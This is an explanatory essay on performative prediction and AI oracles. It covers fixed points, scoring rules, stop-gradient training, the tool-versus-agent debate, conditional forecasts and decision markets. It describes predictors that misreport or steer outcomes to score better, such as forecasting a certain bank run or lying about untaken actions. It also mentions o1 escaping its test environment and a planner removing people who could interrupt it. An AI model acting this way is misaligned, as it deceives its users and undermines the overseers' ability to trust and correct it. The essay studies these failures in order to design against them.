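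A forecaster can improve its score either by matching the outcome more closely or by making the outcome easier to predict. At the best report, a small change gains as much in predictability as it loses in accuracy. If f′(p) is the slope of the response map, the condition for squared error is p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½). The gap between the report p and the resulting probability f(p) disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the report is exactly one half. The bank in the earlier table has no gap at 0.1 or 0.9 because its curve is flat there, so a small change in either announcement has no effect.

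Suppose a forecast influences the event it predicts. If the predictor announces 70%, the event's probability is 70%, and each extra point in the announcement raises that probability by a quarter of a point. Announcing 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Announcing 80% raises the probability to 72.5% and lowers the expected error to 0.205, the minimum possible. A predictor that minimises expected squared error would therefore announce 80%, even though the influence is modest and the only fixed point is 70%.

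The damage can be much greater. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it announces a probability p, the real probability becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would match the real probability, but announcing 100% gives the lowest expected squared error. That announcement makes the real probability 94.6% and the expected error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. An AI graded on accuracy alone would therefore tell readers that the run was certain, and so nearly guarantee it.

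How inaccurate the report can be depends on L, the most the outcome can move per unit of change in the announcement. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the report with the best quadratic score misses the real probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report also lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of the single fixed point. When L is 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and about 16.7 percentage points. The forecaster above missed the real probability by 7.5 points and the fixed point by 10. If the fixed point had been five sixths instead of 70%, the forecaster would have announced 100% when the real probability was 87.5%, reaching both limits.

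Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear response maps. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are toy maps, so the figures give only a rough idea of how far off a real oracle might be.

With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can in a sense fix this. For any given limit on the influence, some proper rules keep the best report as close to the truth as one likes. But these rules are so extreme that an expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on forecasts near two thirds and a few cents on forecasts near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily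 small. They also mention decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several options before somebody chooses one, as another setting in which a proper rule can reward a false forecast.

Even the extreme rules don't settle which fixed point the oracle reports. The exponential rule in the proof gives honest forecasts a higher score the more probability they put on whichever outcome the designer listed first. For the bank in the earlier table, the best announcement is 0.9 if "the bank fails" is listed first and 0.1 if "the bank survives" is. By ordering the list, the designer would largely determine whether the bank fails, very likely without noticing.

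### Training that ignores the influence

The second way of improving the score causes the trouble, so one remedy is to remove it from the training. A learning system usually improves in small steps in the direction that raises its score fastest, called the *gradient*. A *stop-gradient* computes that direction as if the outcome did not depend on the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the resting points of such training are fixed points. The term with f′(p) drops out of the condition for the best report, leaving p − f(p) = 0.

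They also describe it as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part picks the forecast that best fits the current beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to match what would happen if that forecast were made. The game is in equilibrium only when the forecast and the beliefs agree, which happens only at a fixed point.

This kind of training could happen without anyone planning it. A system that learns from historical records can't influence them, so training doesn't reward it for learning to steer outcomes. Lukas Finnveden conceded something similar in the discussion under Maxwell's post. He expected training to favour models that find fixed points if their predictions affected the data used to grade them, but probably not if developers trained the model on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. We can't tell from the training data what a frozen model will do once people start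 acting on its forecasts.

Which fixed point the training reaches depends on where it starts, as it did for the regulator that kept correcting its announcement. The step size also affects whether training reaches a fixed point at all. In the election with the strong underdog effect, moving each forecast all the way to the last result took the forecasts further and further from the fixed point. If the pollster moves only a tenth of the way, his forecasts run 60%, 58.8%, 57.9% and so on, settling at 54.5%.

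Armstrong's deluded oracle has the same blind spot, and it shows that an oracle can reach a fixed point with no intention of steering and still reach a poor one: 4, with a loss of 16, when −2 would have cost 1. (Its slide to −5 in the other runs has no counterpart for probabilities, because there the outcome can never leave the range of possible forecasts.)

Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients to ordinary optimisation because the oracle then reports what it believes and doesn't choose its fixed point to serve a goal. Because it reports what it believes, users can restrict it to cases with only one fixed point, where that fixed point is safe. But a fixed point chosen by accident can still be disastrous, and Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracle would predict only things it can't influence.

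The stop-gradient can also fail without anyone noticing. If the trainers estimate a score for each possible forecast and pick the highest, as the low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oracles do, the calculation again includes the forecast's influence on the outcome. That influence can also return if engineers try many training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss, because a method that makes the world more predictable will tend to have a lower loss. Rubi and Johannes say that an oracle that ignores all effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make training produce one more reliably.

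### The whole map of Armstrong's toy

Each of the four designs leaves its user with one number. The response map behind them is short enough to print, with the fixed points in bold:

| Announced | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Design that reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 | deluded, 30.7% of runs |
| −4 | −6 | 0 | 4 | |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 | low-bandwidth, 49.7% |
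| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 | |
| **−2** | **−2** | 1 | 1 | low-bandwidth, 50.3% |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | counterfactual |
| 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 6.78 | |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | high-bandwidth |
| 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 10.78 | |
| **4** | **4** | 4 | 16 | deluded, 69.3% |
| 5 | 2.67 | 5 | 30.44 | |

The table shows the user that two legitimate announcements, −2 and 4, would come true, and lets the user compare their effects. Of these, 4 is better for a user who wants y to be high, though the outcome will vary widely. A user who mainly wants to know what is coming might prefer −2, or might announce −2.5 and accept that it is slightly false. A user who wants y to average zero would have to announce −1, which is false by one point. The table also gives the counterfactual oracle's answer, which is the average outcome in the row for 0.

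The row for 2.5 is the dangerous one. Its error is zero, meaning that the observed outcome equals the announcement, so on the numbers alone it is a third fixed point and the best forecast in the table. But the row doesn't show that the number comes true because somebody has been tricked or the measurement hacked. A user who picks rows by accuracy would run into the same problem as with the high-bandwidth oracle. To avoid it, the user needs to know how each outcome would come about as well as what it would be.

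The table's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of its entries. Armstrong wrote the formulas himself, so every row here is right. A real predictor would have to supply the rows. If its trainers grade only the row that the user ends up announcing, it isn't penalized for false entries in the other rows, and those entries could push the user towards a row that is easy to predict.

The counterfactual design suggests a way to grade the other rows. The oracle reports that design's one row honestly because its report is never published in the rounds that are graded. The trainers could hide the whole table in some rounds, publish a number drawn at random, and grade the row for that number. The oracle would then score best by making every row accurate. This training would be easy in the toy, which has thousands of identical rounds and where a bad announcement would hurt nobody. A regulator who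 tried it would sometimes have to announce a 90% chance of failure only because that number was drawn, and nine in ten of those banks would fail.

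## Map software and the dispute over tools and agents

A route planner works out several ways to drive somewhere, displays the best ones and leaves the choice to the driver. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Google Maps as a model for safe advanced AI. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to build a superhuman AI with "Friendly" goals, and thought it had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. His argument and the replies to it also apply to response maps, because a response map is meant only to inform its user.

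### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky defined tools and agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, based on existing data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also score well.

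Karnofsky thought this made a tool much safer. It is never instructed to maximise P in the world, since the first step only calculates and the second only displays the result. It can misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone. Users can see the alternatives, change the settings, test the suggestions before relying on them, or ignore them. He put the chance of a bad outcome at over 90% if the Institute built and switched on an AI with goals the Institute believed to be Friendly, partly because complex plans usually fail without feedback.

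He also distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought the Institute saw as agents locked in a box. By his standard, an oracle that picks its forecast to minimize squared error, like Armstrong's high-bandwidth design, is an agent, because it calculates the best-scoring action (announcing a particular number) and then carries it out.

Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. If it skipped the scoring and printed every action beside its predicted outcome, the result would look like the bank regulator's table. A complete response map is in that sense even less of an agent than Google Maps, because it has no P to score outcomes by.

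A response map differs from a simple route planner in what it predicts. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reprints this part of Karnofsky's review, and a commenter there pointed out that the prediction step is ambiguous, since it could predict what would happen if people carried out the action or what would happen if the program recommended it. A simple route planner makes the first kind of prediction when it estimates how long the drive takes on a given road. A response map has to make the second kind, because the announcement is the action. Its calculation therefore includes the effect of the display on the reader. Karnofsky could say that a tool has no reason to mislead because its calculation leaves that effect out, but this defense would not cover a response map.

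### When every driver takes the advice

Google Maps isn't quite as simple as Karnofsky's argument requires, either. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that many drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic. The app can even make driving in an area worse if it gives each driver the route that looks quickest for them alone.

Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb into a city. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes 15 minutes when it is empty and 0.03 minutes more for each driver who uses it. If a planner sends everybody down the back road because it is empty, the drive takes 45 minutes. If it keeps offering each driver whichever road is quicker, 500 people take the back road, both roads take 30 minutes, and a forecast of 30 minutes is correct. But if the planner sends only 250 people down the back road, they arrive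 in 22.5 minutes, nobody else loses any time, and the average falls to about 28 minutes, the lowest possible.

No driver can choose between the last two arrangements by picking a route on the screen. Whoever decides how the planner scores routes makes that choice. The drivers are in the same position as the depositors in the bank example.

Branwen also disputes Karnofsky's claim that Google Maps doesn't maximise anything. Google wants people to use the app, presumably experiments on users constantly to increase that use, and collects data on traffic that the app's own directions have altered. Branwen suggests that the whole system might be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. This is a loose use of "agent", since employees make many of the decisions. Still, a driver who sees only the displayed routes can't tell whether Google chose the route scoring to save time or to keep people using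 the app.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe.

He began with the instruction to go through all possible actions. Route software can't check every route. A standard method, A* search, extends the most promising partial routes first, ranking each by its travel time or distance so far plus an estimate of what remains. Faster versions may miss the best route, but the route they find is longer by at most a known factor. The route the driver sees therefore depends on the search method as well as the driver's request.

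Better predictions wouldn't remove this difficulty. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed decades to find a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. They had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent a search method better than their own intuition. Yudkowsky argued that a planner able to outdo human experts would also have to do original research and write its own programs. For hard questions, the first step of Karnofsky's program, which looks like a calculation, contains a powerful search towards a goal.

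The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger of software that plans its own search in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Branwen quotes. Such software might find that the best way to start is to acquire more computers and remove anyone who could interrupt it. If it did so, the harm would come before the user had anything to approve.

Yudkowsky next argued that people can't check a plan that is too complex for them. The full explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence to produce a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. (Other software can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but a user who relies on it is trusting a second program.) The user still makes the final decision, but can only take the plan on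 trust or reject it.

The designers might therefore require the tool to explain its plans. Yudkowsky replied that they would then have to define a good explanation, and that the obvious definitions go wrong. One definition is that a good explanation leaves the user with accurate beliefs. A commenter, Viliam_Bur, had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment. If the system aims for a good outcome instead, it may tell the user something false that leads him to act well, like the health authority's 50% warning. If it aims to make the user happy, it may persuade him to take drugs.

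Yudkowsky's examples all involve a system that chooses its explanation for the effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool doesn't have to do. Google Maps draws a line on a map by a fixed rule, whatever the driver will think of it, and a program can print a table of announcements and outcomes in the same way. So this part of Yudkowsky's reply is a weak objection to a short response map, which needs neither a clever display nor a search. It is a stronger objection to a map that is too long to print or whose rows need explaining. Yudkowsky also wrote that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion achieves.

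### The pressure to let the tool act

Even if a tool is safe, its owners may turn it into an agent. Branwen's main argument is that agents will outperform tools, so people who use agents will outcompete people who don't.

Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, speeding up the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. The owner has to remove the supervisor to make it any faster. People who played chess with a computer's help chose most of the moves themselves at first. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, and their role has since shrunk to preparing openings.

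Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which problems to spend time on. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data it should perform at least as well. But this argument covers only performance, and an agent that is merely able to behave like a tool gives its user none of the safety that Karnofsky wanted.

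Branwen's most relevant example for forecasting is YouTube, which replaced software that predicted the next video with a system that learns from rewards. He reports that that work's lead author called the new system the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state", which describes steering as well as prediction.

*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If a user asks for the best plan that uses only the user's own resources, the AI may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can refuse, but would then be knowingly accepting a worse plan.

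Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to wait for a theory of Friendliness, so security measures were needed to stop them. That works as a criticism of the Institute, but he concedes that there is pressure to build agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Branwen lists as an opposing view, argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

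Language models provided evidence for both sides. They acquired very broad abilities mostly by learning to predict text, which suggests that a system can become capable without acting in the world. But GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had learned only to predict text, imitated agents so well that Branwen stopped thinking of agents arising inside tools as a mostly theoretical idea. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It also says that companies are making agents on purpose because their users want them.

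By 2026 companies were selling agents that write and run software with little supervision, so Branwen was right that people would choose them. Drexler's forecast is harder to judge, because many of these agents consist of a large predictive model inside a fairly simple program that lets it act. An incident like o1's is weak evidence about a predictor that only outputs a table, because o1 had a task to complete and could run commands.

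The pressure to automate decisions based on a response map depends on how the map is used. A regulator that makes one announcement about a bank has enough time to read a table and would gain little from automation. A website that shows forecasts to millions of people can't have an employee read a table for each of them, so it will probably use software to pick the rows. The predictor and that software together will form an agent.

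### A million versions of one bulletin

The bank's table had 101 rows, plus one for silence, so a regulator could read all of it in a few minutes. With longer announcements, the table soon becomes too long to read. A forecast of five parties' vote shares, in whole percentages, has 4,598,126 possible versions.

Suppose the regulator publishes a bulletin that marks each of twenty banks as either "safe" or "at risk". This 20-bit announcement has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. If a table had one row for each version, an official who spent five seconds on each row, eight hours a day, would need half a year to read it. Ordinary prose has far more versions. If a writer has just two acceptable choices for each word in a 100-word paragraph, the paragraph has about 10³⁰ versions, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

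A map can cover every possible announcement without listing each one. Three lines of formulas gave the bank's probability of failure for any announcement, and a regulator could type any bulletin into a trained model and read off the result. But the regulator can try only a few bulletins this way and has to know which ones to try. For a long announcement, something must search for the versions worth showing, and the search needs an objective that defines "worth showing".

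With a complete table, nobody needs an objective until the user picks a row, but a search needs one from the start, so it matters a great deal who supplies it. The regulator might ask for the ten accurate bulletins after which the fewest banks are likely to fail. In that case the regulator sets the objective, in a form that a parliament or a court can read afterwards, and the software only carries out the search.

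Someone stating a criterion can still forget to include something important. *Tools versus agents*, another post on Karnofsky's distinction, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who reads both plans will see the difference, but a bulletin's drawbacks are harder to spot. The bulletin that saves the most banks might do so by driving one bank's depositors to the other nineteen, and the regulator would see only twenty ratings and a low number of failures. The user can reduce this risk by asking for more outcomes in each row, but has to think of those outcomes first.

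A long search also exaggerates how good its results are, because it favours bulletins whose risk the predictor underestimates, and a longer search tends to find larger underestimates. Suppose that every bulletin would lead to the same average risk of failure, and that the predictor's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best-looking of 101 bulletins will then seem about 5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,048,576 almost 10 points better.

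The system may instead search by a criterion that no user stated. It might minimise expected error, and so favour bulletins that make it easy to predict what happens to the banks. A commercial system might select bulletins that keep readers coming back. Such a system needn't have desires, since its criterion may just be a by-product of training or of the company's business. The regulator still makes the final choice, but the search has more influence on the outcome because it selects which ten of a million bulletins the regulator sees.

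It can be hard to tell whose criterion a search follows. If a user asks only for "sensible options", the system has to decide what is sensible. Yudkowsky noted that Karnofsky's program relied on an unexplained component that would understand what the user wants. A user could at least ask the system to state its criterion, then repeat the search with a different one. If the top ten options change completely, the results depended mostly on the criterion.

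### One model for opposite aims

Kim and Perdomo give a mathematical version of the tool view. Their performative omnipredictor separates the prediction of what people will do from the criterion for judging it.

Let x be what is known about a person and ŷ the decision taken about that person, which may be a forecast that the person hears. The outcome y is either 0 or 1. The true response map, p*(x, ŷ), gives the probability that y = 1 for each x and ŷ, so it is like the map f with a separate curve for each kind of person. A *loss* ℓ(x, ŷ, y) is a user's criterion, and lower is better. For example, the loss (ŷ − y)² rewards accurate forecasts, while 1 − y rewards steering people towards the outcome 1, regardless of accuracy.

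A model p̃ estimates the same probabilities. A user with loss ℓ picks the available decision with the lowest expected loss according to p̃. The model is a performative omnipredictor for a set of losses and a set of rival decision rules if, for every loss in the set, choosing this way gives a real expected loss no more than a small amount ε above that of the best rival rule.

Kim and Perdomo illustrate this with a formula, p* = ½ + βxŷ, in which x and ŷ are each either 1 or −1. To make it concrete, let β be 0.3, let y = 1 mean that one of a candidate's supporters votes, and let ŷ be the forecast that the supporter hears. Half of the supporters come out when they think their vote might decide the race, and half prefer to back a winner. Their chances of voting are:

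| Supporter | Hears "the race is close" | Hears "she is well ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to make a difference | 80% | 20% |
| Likes to back a winner | 20% | 80% |

The candidate's campaign wants her supporters to vote, so its loss is 1 − y. It tells the first group that the race is close and the second that she is well ahead, and 80% of her supporters vote. Her opponent's campaign has the opposite loss, y, so it swaps the two messages, and only 20% vote. Both campaigns can use the same model. If everyone hears the same forecast, half of the supporters vote, whichever forecast it is. The campaigns influence turnout by telling different people different things, and since the race can't be both close and one-sided, they have to mislead somebody.

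A simpler model can miss all of this. Kim and Perdomo show that a standard logistic regression, given only the type of person and the message as separate factors, would predict 50% in every cell, because the two factors predict the outcome only in combination.

Their main result is that a performative omnipredictor exists for any set of bounded losses. Its size depends on how complicated the losses and rival rules are, on the number of decisions and on the permitted error, but not on how complicated human behaviour is. This is possible because the model only has to predict average losses accurately, not match p* everywhere. For each loss, the average that the model predicts must be within ε of the real one, both for each rival rule and for the rules that the model itself recommends.

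The recommended rule's real loss is at most ε above the loss the model predicts for it. That predicted loss is no higher than any rival's, because the user picked the decisions with the lowest predicted loss. A rival's predicted loss is, in turn, at most ε above that rival's real loss. So the recommended rule is guaranteed to do at most 2ε worse than the best rival.

To build such a model, the algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everything, looks for a test that the model fails, corrects the model and repeats. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are k possible decisions, it needs at most k/ε² corrections. With an ε of 0.05, this limit is 40,400 for 101 announcements and about 419 million for the bulletin about twenty banks. The randomised trial required for training would also have to sample from the whole list of a million bulletins. The theory is therefore of little use for announcements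 too long to tabulate.

It also assumes that a forecast changes the outcome but not the person's features or who is in the population, so it doesn't cover people who change their features to get a better prediction, such as loan applicants who open extra accounts to improve a credit score. The model also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own features and message. Depositors in a bank run react to one another, so the model can't treat them as separate cases. One could treat each bank as a single case, but that would again involve random announcements about banks.

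### Where the separation stops

Kim and Perdomo say that their approach moves the need for technical expertise from the user to the designer, so the user can concentrate on choosing the loss. The user has to write the aim as a formula, which makes the aim easier for others to question.

The separation doesn't ensure that the aim is good. The opponent's campaign can use the map as effectively as the candidate's own. In another passage that Branwen quotes, Bostrom warned that an oracle that works exactly as intended would still give its operator immense power, which the operator might hold illegitimately or use against the common good. With a response map, the audience is most at risk. Limits on who may use the map, or which losses they may enter, would help, but someone outside the model has to set and enforce them.

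The separation also doesn't prevent someone from building the model into an agent. Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent if someone replaces the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to carry it out, and a few lines of code can make a program announce the best row of a response map. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that good planning tools would speed up dangerous agents once those arrive. It considers whether people should therefore develop agents faster and tools more slowly, so that agents arrive before the tools become too good. That would make sense only if agents were coming anyway and early ones were weak enough to control.

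The guarantee also does not cover a predictor that fills in false entries to influence the user, or how ordering and omitting rows affects the reader.

Bostrom suggested that designers might build an oracle to refuse any question if it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences. This could prevent some of the worst misuse. But the oracle would then be choosing its responses to influence outcomes, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do.

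## Forecasts conditional on actions, and lies about the options not taken

The tables for the bank and the epidemic have a row for each thing the user might announce. Most users can do more than make announcements. A health authority can close schools, and a bank regulator can lend a bank money or guarantee its deposits. Such a user may want a *conditional forecast*, a separate forecast for each action they might take. Researchers have studied conditional forecasts in more depth than the map over announcements, and have also examined whether an expert would fill in the table truthfully.

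A row of a response map specifies what the audience hears, and its prediction has to include how people react, whereas a row of a conditional forecast specifies what somebody does. For example, "If the schools close, the hospitals will overflow with probability 20%" doesn't depend on what persuaded the authority to close them. But if the user's only possible action is to make an announcement, the two tables are the same, so an expert who has a reason to lie in a conditional forecast can have the same reason to lie in a response map.

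### When the forecast's own influence drops out

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij work out when conditioning on an action solves the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes. They call an outcome *forecast-invariant* given the action if the forecast makes no further difference to it. This means that P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) stands for issuing the forecast F.

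In their Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. As with the health authority's warning, no single number is correct, but a pair of forecasts can be correct if it gives a probability of 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers read both, choose distancing, and few people fall ill. The forecasts influence the policymakers' choice but not the effect of distancing on infections.

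A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. Forecast-invariance follows if, in this graph, the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. To see why hidden factors matter, suppose a cautious public pushes its government towards distancing and also catches fewer infections whatever its government does. After a mild forecast, only governments with cautious publics impose distancing, while after an alarming one they all do. The average number of infections "with distancing" is then higher after the alarming forecast, even though the forecast changed only which governments acted.

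Boeken and his co-authors prove that this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists when we know only the graph, which shows which things can influence which. If some other route from forecast to outcome remains open, there are always some numbers that fit the graph and leave no correct forecast. If we know more about the numbers, we may still find one, as in the bank example, where three announcements were true even though the forecast affected the outcome.

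The actions also have to be described in enough detail. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) imagines a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence the meal, for example by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it, which leads them to order something cheap.

The same condition determines whether a table stays true after publication. Suppose a regulator privately learns that a bank has a 15% chance of failing if the state does nothing and a 2% chance if the state guarantees the deposits. If the regulator publishes both figures before deciding, some depositors may see the 15% figure and withdraw their money, which would make that figure too low. Separate rows for different levels of withdrawals could keep the table true, but the regulator can't choose how much depositors withdraw.

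Publishing a whole response map can itself change the outcome, as in the bank example. A predictor could add a row for "the whole table is published", but depositors would read that row too. Its entry would therefore have to be a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after depositors react to it, and there might be several or none.

### How a false row can pay

Suppose a user can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.05. An expert who knows both probabilities forecasts each action's chance of success, and the user takes the action with the higher forecast. The expert receives 1 − (p − y)² for the action taken, where p is the forecast for that action and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expert receives nothing for the other forecast, because nobody sees what the other action would have done.

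If the expert reports 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B, the user takes A and the expert earns 0.76 on average. If the expert reports 0 for A and 0.05 for B, the user takes B and the expert earns 0.9525 on average. The lie raises the expert's pay by a quarter and cuts the user's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The user can't detect it from the results, because even over a hundred consultations B will succeed about five times, as the expert predicted.

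As with single forecasts, the expert benefits from the lie because it makes the outcome easier to predict. The expert prefers the action whose result is closest to certain, even if that action is certain to fail.

In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If engineers keep retraining a predictor on the latest results, its forecasts go back and forth across the threshold. If they train it to make the best-scoring single forecast, it settles on exactly 70%, the patients get no extra care, and 90% of them die. Conditional forecasts don't help by themselves, because the best-scoring pair is 90% without extra care and a false, higher figure with it, so the patients again get no extra care. The predictor's expected squared error is then 0.09,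 compared with 0.16 if its forecasts had been accurate and the patients had received care.

The same could happen with the health authority's table. If the trainers graded only the row the authority used, the predictor would score better by entering 0.95 beside every warning instead of the true 0.2. Warnings would then look worse than saying nothing (0.9), and the authority would have no reason to warn anyone.

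In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring formula, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can fix this. As Hudson restates the theorem, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that an expert does best by being honest about the chosen action and that a user who always takes the action with the best forecast takes the one that is actually best. Designers like symmetric rules because they would otherwise have to specify how good or bad each outcome is, which is hard for an AI system that might affect almost anything.

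Even the row the user tests may be false. In the example, the expert has no reason to misstate B's chances, but that depends on how the user chooses. Suppose another user takes the unpredictable action whenever the forecast for the predictable one is close to the truth. An expert might then misstate that forecast just enough to get the predictable action chosen, and accept a small loss of accuracy. Boeken and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no ordinary scoring rule keeps experts honest for every way a user might respond to their forecasts, even when the outcomes are forecast-invariant.

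They also suggest a remedy for repeated decisions, which is to stop rewarding predictability. Part of the squared error comes from chance rather than from the expert's mistakes. If the user takes the same action at least twice after a forecast, the results give an unbiased estimate of that part, which the user can subtract. In the example, the expert would then expect a penalty of zero whether it was honest or lied about A, so it would have no incentive to do one rather than the other.

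### Choosing at random so that every row counts

In the decision markets the economist Robin Hanson proposed, traders bet on what will happen under each action. The organiser picks an action after seeing the prices and cancels all bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a second reason to lie in such a market, unrelated to predictability.

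A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts developer A at 60% and B at 80%. An expert knows that A's true figure is 70% and that the market's figure for B is correct. If the expert corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's figure. The expert loses nothing on the false figure for B, because the manager cancels the bets on B.

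Chen and colleagues show that a market can make honest forecasts strictly better for experts than dishonest ones only if the organiser gives every action some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree about only one action, and the organiser will certainly not take it, no result can bear on their disagreement. At least one of them would therefore do as well by submitting the other's forecast as by submitting their own.

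If every action has some chance of being chosen, the organiser can make honesty the expert's best strategy by dividing the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the user in the earlier example takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The division cancels those probabilities, so the expert's expected pay is the sum of the expected scores for both forecasts, whichever action the user favours. Honesty earns 0.76 + 0.9525 = 1.7125, while reporting 0 for A earns 0.4 + 0.9525 = 1.3525, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

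The user's chance of success falls only slightly, from 60% to 59.45%. The payments are a bigger problem. When the user takes the 1% option, the expert's score is multiplied by 100. If the user cut the chance to one in 10,000, the multiplier would be 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's worst-case loss has no upper limit if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities also make the experts' rewards vary widely.

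Some actions are too bad to take even rarely. No hospital would withhold treatment at random to keep its forecaster honest about what happens to untreated patients. Hudson also points out that people may not know the exact probability that they would choose each action, and that training an AI this way takes more data as these probabilities shrink.

The decision need not be random if the experts are uncertain enough about it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers experts who report without seeing each other's reports, so none of them can be sure which action the combined reports will favour. Each expert therefore thinks every action has some chance of being chosen, and under certain conditions that is enough to make honesty strictly best. A single AI predictor would not face this uncertainty if it knew how its user decides.

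### Paying the expert with shares

Another approach does without the full table. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its result, and always follows the recommendation. They show that the firm should in effect give or sell the expert shares in the project. If a share pays £1 when the action succeeds, the expert expects 60p from recommending A and 5p from recommending B, so recommends A.

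The firm can also learn the recommended action's chance of success by selling shares at rising prices and seeing how many the expert buys. Suppose the first share costs 1p, the second 2p and so on. An expert who recommends A buys about 60 shares, stopping when the price reaches what a share is worth, and expects a profit of £17.70. An expert who recommends B would buy about five and expect to make 10p. Since the prices don't depend on the action, the expert still gains most by recommending A.

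Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can't strictly reward honesty about anything beyond which action to recommend and that action's expected value to the firm. For example, suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an expert paid for accuracy would recommend the bad one. The firm therefore learns what to do and roughly what it is worth, but gets no trustworthy forecast of the individual outcomes and no table of alternatives.

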